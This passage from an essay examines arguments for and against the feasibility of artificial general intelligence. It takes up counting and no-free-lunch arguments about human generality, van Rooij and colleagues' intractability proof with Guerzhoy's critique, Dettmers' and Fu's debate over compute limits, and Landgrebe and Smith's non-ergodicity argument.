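A rough estimate shows that human brains could do only a tiny fraction of these tasks. A brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If it took 100 bits to record which cells a synapse joins and how strongly, 10^16 bits would describe a whole brain, so there could be at most 2^(10^16) different brains. Even if each could do a billion of the tasks, together they would cover almost none of them.

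But the numbers grow so fast that this result does not depend on the million fibres.

| Yes-or-no inputs | Possible patterns | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024 |
| 54 | about 1.8 × 10^16 | about 2^(1.8 × 10^16) |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | about 2^(10^301,030) |

With 54 inputs, there are already more possible tasks than possible brains. Given enough inputs, the possible tasks outnumber the possible states of any finite device. Even a computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have its states outnumbered at 266 inputs. If this computer is also "ridiculously specialized", the count doesn't distinguish human beings from any other finite device.

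Almost all the tasks in the count are also patternless, like almost all long strings of 0s and 1s, so no learner could do better than guess at the answers it has not yet seen. Nobody could even set such a task, because stating it would take a list of about 10^301,030 answers. If we count only the tasks that someone could state exactly in a book of a million characters, at eight bits per character, there are at most 2^8,000,000. There are far more possible brains than that, enough for each of these tasks to have a different one. The count doesn't show that a child could grow up to have any of those brains, because that depends on learning.

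Fridman objected that the brain seems impressively good at adapting. LeCun answered that people only seem general because they cannot imagine the tasks that are beyond them. He gave the example of a gas, which physicists describe by a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, while treating the rest of the information, the position and momentum of every molecule, as entropy. LeCun thinks the molecules may be moving in a strongly structured way that people cannot perceive. That is possible, but it cannot make the counting argument work, because the proof that almost all long strings have no short program does not depend on what anyone can perceive.

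In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, Hassabis gives a different account of where structure comes from. He observes that most things in nature, from a cell's behaviour to a planet's orbit, have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time. This suggests to him that they have patterns a neural network could learn. The molecules of a gas don't fit this idea well, because they keep no stable arrangement. But the gas's pressure and temperature follow simple laws, and these are usually what people who work with gases need to know.

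### A scrambled optic nerve

LeCun also gave Fridman a better argument, about a task with plenty of structure. He imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that reconnects the million fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but neighbouring points in the scene now arrive at distant places in the visual cortex. Neurons there connect mainly to nearby neurons, so LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other children.

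A computer could probably undo the device's scrambling. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could record which fibres tend to agree and work out the original layout from that. If LeCun is right that a child could not learn to see through the device, then scrambled vision has regularities that a machine could learn and a person could not. This would refute the claim that people can learn whatever is learnable.

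Yann LeCun argues that humans are not general learners, because a child whose optic nerve fibres were shuffled in infancy would not learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tested this, and the visual cortex may be more adaptable than he thinks. Convolutional networks also assume that neighbouring pixels are related, yet in experiments by Goldblum and colleagues they predicted well from tables of data in which neighbouring entries had no special relation. The child would also still learn to talk, sing and do sums. The example is good evidence that human vision has a strong inductive bias, but every learner needs a bias, and people might still learn a very wide range of skills with theirs.

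### Chess, echolocation and blind spots

On the podcast, LeCun also used chess as evidence, saying that "we suck" at it because people don't have enough memory to search through many possible continuations. Goldfeder and colleagues develop the point with Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. They add that many animals can do things that people cannot do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

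This objection confuses how well a learner performs with the range of things it can learn. Someone who plays chess, tennis and the violin moderately well has a wider range than someone who can only play chess, however brilliantly. The existence argument is about range, and it requires only a human level of performance. Hassabis similarly replied that Carlsen is limited by finite memory and time, but that it is amazing that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that certain errors do not by themselves show that an AI system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Losing to a chess program does not by itself show that a person lacks it either.

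Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution, and only poorly to others. But LeCun himself has a good counterexample. In *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, Currin (2024) reports him saying that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, and driving played no part in human evolution. Perhaps driving relies on older abilities, such as judging distances and moving around obstacles. In that case, a fixed stock of old abilities was enough to learn a new kind of skill, and builders of general AI would be very happy with a machine that had such a stock.

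Bats can echolocate partly because their voices and ears suit it. Some blind people learn to detect obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though much less precisely than bats. A person's body limits which skills she can practise, but that is different from being unable to learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues write that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling. People judge their range by the tasks they can think of, which mostly suit their minds, so they would feel general whether or not they were. Intelligence tests have the same weakness, as Chollet pointed out in 2019, because their designers include only tasks that people can perform and recognise. But the evidence for the existence argument is the skills people have acquired, not the feeling of being general, and blind spots elsewhere do not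 reduce those skills.

### Tasks that no person could learn

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, lists several things people can't do, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of the back of someone's eye whether they smoke. Narrow AI systems could already do both in 2020, and Yampolskiy thinks people could never learn to without computers. The paper opens with a joke in which a company defends its "human-level" AI, which cannot multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number, by explaining that most people can't either.

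He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Machines can learn some things that people can't, so he argues that people are not general by this definition. To identify such tasks, he suggests estimating how fast a person can process the information involved and checking whether the task would take longer than 120 years, a generous human lifespan.

This test works better for some tasks than for others. A person adding ten billion numbers at one per second would need more than 300 years, while a computer doing a billion additions per second would need ten seconds. But anyone who can add already has the skill and lacks only the time. Identifying smokers from eye photographs is a better example of something people can't learn, but lack of time may not be the reason. A doctor who looked at one photograph every ten seconds for eight hours a day would see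 a million in less than a year. If she still couldn't spot the smokers, the pattern would be too faint or complicated for her eyes and brain to pick up.

A bigger problem with Yampolskiy's definition is that no computable machine meets it either. By the diagonal argument, every computable learner fails to learn some sequence that another learner can learn. No AI could therefore be an AGI by his definition, yet he describes AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs and expects it to be far beyond human control. He sometimes limits its scope to what an agent could learn efficiently, which may avoid the contradiction but leaves the boundary unclear. Contrary to his claim, the no-free-lunch theorems still apply to an AI that can choose among many algorithms, because the algorithms and the rule for choosing among them together form an algorithm, which has the same average performance as any other.

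Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, has more careful evidence about human limits. People are bad at planning more than a few years ahead and at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads, and they cannot cope with spaces of four or more dimensions. His most revealing example is a puzzle about a traveller who has to visit every town on a map. People do much worse at finding the longest route than the shortest. They even do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to always go to the farthest unvisited town. Both versions have the same towns and possible routes, so the difference must come from the people. They seem to have an ability to spot short routes that doesn't help them find long ones.

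Some of these limits matter less than others, because a person who lacks a quick, intuitive way of doing a task may still have a slow one. Someone with pencil and paper can multiply two ten-digit numbers by the method taught at school, which takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Mathematicians routinely use algebra to work with four dimensions, even if they can't picture them. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is "general" only in the limited sense that it covers the tasks and domains within human experience, and that its generality is a matter of degree.

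### What "general" should mean

Part of this dispute is verbal, since the participants use "general" for at least five different things.

| Sense of "general" | What it requires | Do people qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, at its fullest | Do well in every computable environment | No, and neither does any computer |
| Hassabis's reply to LeCun | Learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data | Only in a weak sense, which simple methods also meet |
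| Yampolskiy | Learn anything that any other agent can learn | No, and neither does any computer |
| Chollet's "universality" | Handle any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe | Probably not |
| Chollet's "generality" | Handle tasks within human experience | Roughly, because the definition takes people as its standard |

Goldfeder and colleagues object that the last sense is circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then holds up human beings as the model of generality. They are right about the word "general", but the existence argument works without it. Step 1 can be reworded as "a human being can learn the range of skills that human beings learn", and the conclusion is then that a physical system with that range is possible. Defenders of AGI who define it by learning need only this conclusion from the argument. Calling the human range "specialized"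 doesn't change which skills it includes or what a machine with the same range could do.

LeCun accepts this conclusion and goes beyond it. In the Columbia lecture that Currin describes, he said he hated the term AGI but believed that machines could reach human-level intelligence. At a conference in Paris in 2025, he called the term "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He has also said that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain where humans are intelligent. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that most people would count this as AGI. LeCun's statement that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" is therefore not expert testimony that AGI is infeasible.

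He does disagree with other researchers about how to reach AGI and when it will arrive. He told the podcast that people who expect AGI in a year or two are delusional, and that language models will not lead to it. Hassabis is more optimistic, but does not entirely disagree. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance within the decade and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. Engineers often disagree about whether a particular design will work, and neither man's position on this depends on whether human beings are general learners.

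Chollet also raises the substantive question of whether human learning is a single mechanism that would work for almost any task in our universe, or a broad but ad hoc collection of abilities that evolution put together for human purposes. If it is a single mechanism, finding it would more or less complete AI research, and reverse-engineering the brain could be the quickest way to find it. If it is a collection, AI builders would have no single mechanism to find and would have to choose which tasks they want their machines to learn.

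The evidence favors something in between. The puzzle about the longest route and the difficulty with four dimensions suggest that people depend on particular biases, while reading, calculus and driving suggest that those biases extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them. Hassabis and LeCun are also closer on this question than their language implies. Hassabis concedes that a finite system must specialize, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as capable of quickly learning "a wide range of incredible things". They still disagree about how wide that range is compared with what machines could learn, and about how fast a learner with a wider range could be, and only experiments with learners can settle those questions.

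### One person or all of humanity

Step 1 of the existence argument mentions "a human being", but much of the evidence for it comes from humanity as a whole. Hassabis's examples are science and the 747, and no single person could design and build a 747. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish the claim that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things from the claim that human intelligence can specialize in "any" task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. People often treat these as the same claim.

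The existence of doctors, plumbers and grandmasters shows only that for every skill there is some person who masters it. This is reading A, applied to brains instead of algorithms. The second claim sounds like reading B, on which a single learner can master any skill it trains on. Reading B would require that the same child could have become a doctor, a plumber or a grandmaster. This can't be tested directly, because nobody can raise the same child more than once, but it is almost certainly false at the highest levels of skill. Yampolskiy notes that only a tiny fraction of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics.

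At ordinary levels of skill, the evidence for reading B is much better. A baby adopted from Korea into a Portuguese family grows up speaking Portuguese as well as the neighbours' children, and most people can learn any of a great many jobs. People's genes are also nearly identical, so the genetic instructions for building a human learner hardly vary between a plumber and a physicist. This evidence is enough for the existence argument if the goal is a machine with the competence of ordinary adults. But if the goal is a machine that could learn to be a Carlsen or an Einstein, depending on its training, no person is known to have that range.

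Tools complicate the comparison further. People who write things down can store far more information than they can remember, and people with computers can do the tasks on Yampolskiy's list, since people built the systems that do them. He therefore limits his claim to people without computers. That is reasonable if the question is what a brain can learn, because a person who copies moves from a chess engine hasn't learned to play chess. But a fair test would then give tools such as a calculator and a search engine to both the AI system and the person, or to neither.

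The comparison with all of humanity also depends on how skills spread. A radiologist can't transfer her training to a translator, who would have to spend years acquiring it. Yampolskiy points out that AI could, at least in theory, combine everything that separate systems have learned. In 2020 he thought that a system with all the abilities of the AI of the time would outperform any individual person, averaged over all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. That average is a poor measure, because everyone ties if all problems count equally. But he is right that engineers can combine the skills of many narrow systems by sending each request to one that can handle it.

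A collection of narrow systems would still differ from humanity in how it gains new skills. When programming appeared in the 1940s, some people learned it and then taught others. The collection would gain such a skill only when somebody trained another system. To match humanity, a machine would have to do that training itself, so a definition of AGI based on learning is as appropriate for comparisons with humanity as for comparisons with one person.

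## Arguments from limited time, data and energy

The existence argument shows at most that a machine that can learn as broadly as humans is physically possible. Some critics accept this but argue that engineers will never build one, because they would run out of time, training data or energy first. For example, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues try to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that creating human-like AI through machine learning is intractable.

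The table shows how fast the time needed to solve an intractable problem grows. It compares how long a computer that carries out a billion steps a second would take with a method that needs n³ steps for a problem of size n and with one that needs 2^n steps.

| Size n | Method with n³ steps | Method with 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
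| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows like some fixed power of n, as in the middle column. A fast method for any "NP-hard" problem would yield fast methods for thousands of others, including many scheduling problems that people have worked on for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and the proof assumes this.

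### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person does in it, such as a question with a reply. The samples come from a distribution D, which sets how likely each pair is.

Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a human in new situations slightly more often than chance would allow. In symbols,

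P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the size of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in s. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The learning method can also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success has a similar lower limit.

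Suppose a question has 1,000 possible replies and a person might give ten of them. A reply picked at random would be one of those ten 1 percent of the time, so a program that succeeds 1.1 percent of the time could meet the standard set by van Rooij and colleagues. They set it this low on purpose, reasoning that if even this much is intractable, building a convincing artificial human must be at least as hard.

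Their proof is a reduction, meaning it uses a supposed fast method for one problem to solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a set of samples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of limited length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which. The problem is known to be hard because of a 2022 theorem by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.

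1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours". There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is one half.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples, repeating the whole process if the method sometimes fails.
4. If a short program can predict every label, the method will eventually find one that beats a coin toss. If no short program can beat a coin toss, the method will never find one. So the test reveals which case is true.

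The test is fast. For example, 100,000 new samples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51 percent of the time from one that is right 50 percent of the time, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, AI-by-Learning has none either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI through machine learning is "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

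### Which samples the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in step 2. The letter D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on them, and using it on them in step 2 is unjustified.

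Van Rooij and colleagues could say that the distribution D was meant to be arbitrary, and their appendix does require a method that works for any distribution. The proof is then valid, but it concerns methods that can learn any pattern an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some such patterns cannot be learned in practice. For example, a program can scramble each string with a secret key and use one bit of the result as the label. With a good scrambling method, the labels look random to anyone without the key, even though a short program produces them all.

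According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample efficiently. But that restriction still allows scrambled labels and distributions full of ungrammatical strings that people would almost never write. Human behaviour is far more structured. Someone modelling the moves of human chess players, for example, can immediately rule out most distributions because they ignore the rules of chess.

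Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so one can replace "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and the proof still works. It would then imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. In case someone calls this success a fluke, he offers the even easier task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A program can do this by averaging the pixel values and comparing the result with 128, but the same proof would imply that learning to do it is intractable too.

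The underlying mistake is to treat every problem in a hard class as hard. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can be satisfied by setting each of a set of variables to true or false. If no condition involves more than two variables, a fast method can solve the problem. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list, just as showing that human behaviour is intractable to learn requires using some fact about human behaviour.

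This also undermines the idea that, because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard as the theorem implies. Perfect data and a free choice of methods make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every distribution makes it much harder, since real engineers only have to handle ours.

The low standard of success is a problem for van Rooij and colleagues too. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, predicting that behaviour even slightly better than chance would be intractable across a growing range of situations. A program that guessed the next word in a human text at random from a list of 50,000 would be right once in 50,000 tries, and language models do far better than that. The theorem allows some distributions to be easy, and their success is strong evidence that human writing is one of the easier ones.

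Children raise a similar difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues find it useful to understand human cognition as a form of computation. If it is, a child's brain is a computing device that learns human behaviour from a few years of experience. Evolution supplied some of the biases that make this possible, and engineers may find them hard to reproduce. But Ingenia is allowed to use any conceivable method, including one with a child's biases.

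### Whether the proof can be repaired

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI through learning is tractable. He thinks a proof of intractability is conceivable but would have to overcome several obstacles. The first is defining human behaviour mathematically, because nobody can prove a theorem about a distribution described only in words. One could also try to prove that the human distribution is "almost" arbitrary, so that the difference doesn't matter. He would find such a proof very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not give one.

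Another approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that can't be learned. People can follow step-by-step procedures, including ones that encrypt messages, so their behaviour may contain some of the hard patterns. Guerzhoy doubts this for two reasons. First, people have limited working memory and usually need pencil and paper for long procedures. If the training data include the notes, learning may be easy, and if they don't, the task becomes unnatural. Nobody can learn to predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers, so failing to do so is no more a shortcoming of AI than of people. Second, people may not carry out arbitrary procedures at all. They may only use procedures close to ones that programmers have already written down, and a system could learn those from the code.

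A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. Every real learning method has one, and a suitable bias can make a problem easy even when a blind search would take impractically long. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover a good bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that they can't.

Guest and van Rooij restated their view in a 2026 article for psychologists, where they now predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. They describe the AI systems that companies can build in the meantime as decoys, which seem to have human-like minds but don't. They do not answer Guerzhoy. They also compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. The comparison is a good warning to psychologists who want to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. But a harbour master needs only an accurate tide table,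 and a machine that did a radiologist's job would be just as useful whether or not it explained how radiologists think.

### Energy spread over many tasks

Even if each human skill is easy to learn, learning thousands of them might take more time, data and energy than anyone has. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will beat generalists because generalists must spread finite energy over endless tasks, and they support this with examples from ecology and markets. In ecology, an organism that can live in many environments has traits suited to each but never the ideal combination for any one of them, so natural selection tends to favor a close fit to local conditions. In markets, firms that perform too badly go out of business. Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI models to be eliminated in the same way if they are too costly, unreliable or inaccurate for the work people need done.

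The energy argument depends on how much different tasks have in common. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of energy, and training a system to a professional standard at one task takes 10 units. If the tasks have nothing in common, the laboratory can train the system on 100 of them. Spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, the same energy gives each one a tenth of what it needs, and over a million tasks it gives each one a ten-thousandth.

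Now suppose that 9 of the 10 units go into things that all the tasks require, such as understanding instructions, and only 1 into the task itself. The laboratory needs to use those 9 units only once. The first task still takes 10 units, but each further task takes 1, so 1,000 units are enough for 991 tasks.

| Share of training that all tasks have in common | Cost of the first task | Cost of each further task | Tasks that 1,000 units can cover |
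|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 199 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 991 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 9,901 |

Separate specialists for 991 tasks would need 9,910 units, because each would have to learn the common part again. Which approach is more efficient therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, and the amount of energy available doesn't determine this.

Goldfeder and colleagues point out that tasks trained together sometimes interfere with each other by competing for space in the network or pushing its weights in opposite directions, which researchers call negative transfer. If interference raised the resources needed for every task from 10 units to 12, the laboratory could train on only 83 tasks. But Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have a common structure. Both sides therefore accept that the effect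 depends on the tasks, but they disagree about which case is typical of the skills people care about.

With infinitely many tasks, the energy budget runs out in every row of the table, because each new task uses at least a tenth of a unit. But a real machine will only ever meet finitely many tasks, and the argument also assumes that the energy needed for a new task never falls below some minimum, which isn't always true. Someone who knows how to add doesn't have to learn each new sum separately. If the first task used 10 units and every later task used half as much as the one before, infinitely many tasks would use only 20 units in total. The energy argument therefore relies on the same premise as the argument from the variety of human skills, that new tasks keep arriving that have little in common with the old ones.

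Ecology and markets also have successful generalists. Rats and crows thrive in places where conditions keep changing. Most people have replaced their camera, alarm clock and road atlas with a phone, although a good camera still takes better pictures. For many purposes, a specialized tool isn't better by enough to justify having a separate one.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example from AI is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on predicting the shapes of proteins after being designed and trained for only that purpose. They do not think that favoring specialists conflicts with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods based on expert knowledge. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge about proteins, but think a system will still gain from specializing in proteins.

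Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a generalist could keep up with specialists if it developed specialised parts inside itself. Some large models already send each request to a subset of their own weights, which Goldfeder and colleagues see as an admission that specialisation is necessary. It may be, but it is no obstacle to AGI, just as having separate departments doesn't stop one hospital from offering both surgery and radiology. Even reading C doesn't require a system to use the same weights for every task. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend combining specialists into larger systems, and most defenders of AGI would be satisfied if such a system could do or learn whatever people can.

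### Whether computing is running out

Tim Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is best known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues from physics. A computer has to bring information together before it can process it, and moving information takes more time and energy the further it travels. This is why a processor's larger memories, which are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic, are slower than its small ones. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily fit an enormous number of arithmetic circuits on one chip, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to use them.

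He thinks graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Using fewer bits saves memory and time, but he argues that any further reduction will involve a trade-off. Better ways of connecting chips in racks will still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

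A second claim is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal improvement in a model needs ten times as much computing as the last. If the price of computing falls tenfold between improvements, each one costs the same. If the price stops falling after a $100 million training run, the next four runs cost $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. In December 2025, Dettmers predicted that further scaling would become physically infeasible in one year, or maybe two.

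If Dettmers is right that each improvement takes exponentially more resources, progress will slow down. But to show that AGI will not happen, as his title claims, he would need to know how many more improvements it requires, and he gives no estimate. If it needs one or two, the growing demand for resources will not prevent it. His rule also weakens the case for specialists. If every step up in quality takes ten times as much energy, a system that divides its energy equally among 100 unrelated tasks is only two steps behind a specialist that spends the same total on one of them, as long as the tasks don't interfere with one another.

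Dettmers supports his view by arguing that one can calculate the number of neurons in a primate's brain almost exactly from the calories it eats. Cooking gave early humans more calories, which allowed larger brains. He thinks that brains cannot grow any further, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply herself and a child with a bigger one. But this limit comes from digestion, so it doesn't restrict the size of machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Today's computers are far less efficient than brains, so this doesn't show that the data centre could do the work of that many brains. But the human brain does show that human-level intelligence needs very little energy when the design is good enough.

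Guerzhoy (2026) distinguishes arguments that a task is intractable from arguments that learning it would take more examples than anyone could collect. Dettmers makes the second kind of argument about robots. He holds that true AGI would have to do physical work, that robots improve with data much as language models do, and that data from the physical world are too expensive. He adds that specialised machines already run factories, and that many of the remaining jobs, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth automating. That last point doesn't show that general-purpose robots are infeasible, because a robot could be general even if nobody bought it. The point about data is stronger, but it assumes that robots will go on learning as inefficiently as they do now, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours with very little new data.

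A week after Dettmers's essay, Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, published a reply arguing that existing chips are badly underused (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often achieve only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. When companies run finished models for users, the figure is often below 10 percent. Fu expects large gains from better software and from training with 4-bit numbers. He also describes current models as lagging indicators, because their developers trained them on older hardware and had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

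Raising chip use from 20 percent to 100 percent would give developers five times as much computing for training. This gain can happen only once, and if each improvement takes ten times as much computing, it yields about 70 percent of one improvement. Dettmers would also object that much of the unused capacity is unusable, because chips are often idle while data arrives from memory. Fu attributes more of the gap between chips' theoretical and actual performance to software, which people can rewrite, than Dettmers does.

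Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on Matt Turck's podcast. According to Turck's summary of *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agree that AI's impact will come from useful products that spread through the economy, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are already valuable. Fu thinks agents can now help write the specialised code that makes GPUs run fast, one of the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers is also enthusiastic about agents. He wrote that month that an AI model had produced more than 95 percent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

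The larger clusters have since been built. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Astra set records on tests of advanced mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and computer work. Dettmers was wrong to suggest that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, after which models would no longer improve in meaningful ways. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived, but Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) says the stock market did not react. Huang was not a neutral judge, since Nvidia sold the chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

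One of Astra's results also supports Fu's emphasis on software. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI 3, the model scored 62.7 percent with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own. The Next Web attributes the difference to the software, because the model's weights were the same. OpenAI's software may have used more computing during the test, but the improvement needed no further training.

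Huang wrote that another 400,000 chips would come online next. Using all 500,000 for a training run as long as Astra's would give OpenAI five times as much computing. If Astra's training also ran at about 20 percent of capacity, using the chips at full capacity would multiply that by five again. The total would be 25 times Astra's computing, or about 1.4 of the tenfold steps in the example above, without any better or additional chips. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach AGI. Dettmers's forecast allows scaling to continue until the end of 2027 at the latest, so Astra's success doesn't refute it, but large gains from bigger training runs after that date would.

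## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Van Rooij and Dettmers argue that AGI would need too much computing. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that no amount of computing would be enough, because nobody could supply a suitable program to run. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, rule out even a machine with the general abilities of a crow. Their argument, slightly rearranged, goes like this:

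1. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
3. Nobody can build a mathematical model that adequately predicts what a complex system will do.
4. The only way to build an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, which requires such a model.
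5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their argument does not appeal to a soul. They think the brain obeys the laws of physics. The weather also obeys those laws, yet nobody can predict whether it will rain at noon three months from now.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The parts of a complex system come and go and change roles, and different kinds of parts interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on the system at once, a supply of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings shifts. Small initial differences can grow large. Their October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, is based mainly on another feature from their list, non-ergodicity.

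### A gamble that ruins the typical player

In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives about the same average as rolling 6,000 dice once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which the two averages differ. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is

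½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her factor per round is therefore

√0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5 percent. The table follows players who start with $100.

| Rounds | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player who wins half her rounds |
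|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14 percent of players are ahead, and a tiny number of extremely lucky ones pull up the average. A player who judged the gamble by that average would badly overestimate her own prospects.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning as follows. A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n training examples,

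(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the program's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. This average is a good guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, so the future will always contain situations that the training data did not represent. A low error in training then guarantees nothing, and nobody can collect an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces.

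One difficulty is that the gamble is easy to learn. From a few hundred rounds, a program could learn both multipliers, estimate the odds and calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. But their own example shows that a non-ergodic system can have patterns, so the lack of regularity is a separate premise. That premise is doubtful for human behaviour. They accept, for example, that language models capture the patterns of mostly correct syntax.

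Non-ergodicity is also different from a change in the distribution. Suppose someone draws one of two bent coins from a bag and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The long-run share of heads will be 90 or 10 percent, never the 50 percent average across the two coins, so the process is non-ergodic. But the coin's odds never change, and after 20 tosses an observer can predict the rest about as well as anyone could. A town that grows by 2 percent every year keeps reaching sizes it has never had before, but its next size is easy to predict. So a future that differs from the past may still follow a rule that a program can learn from the past.

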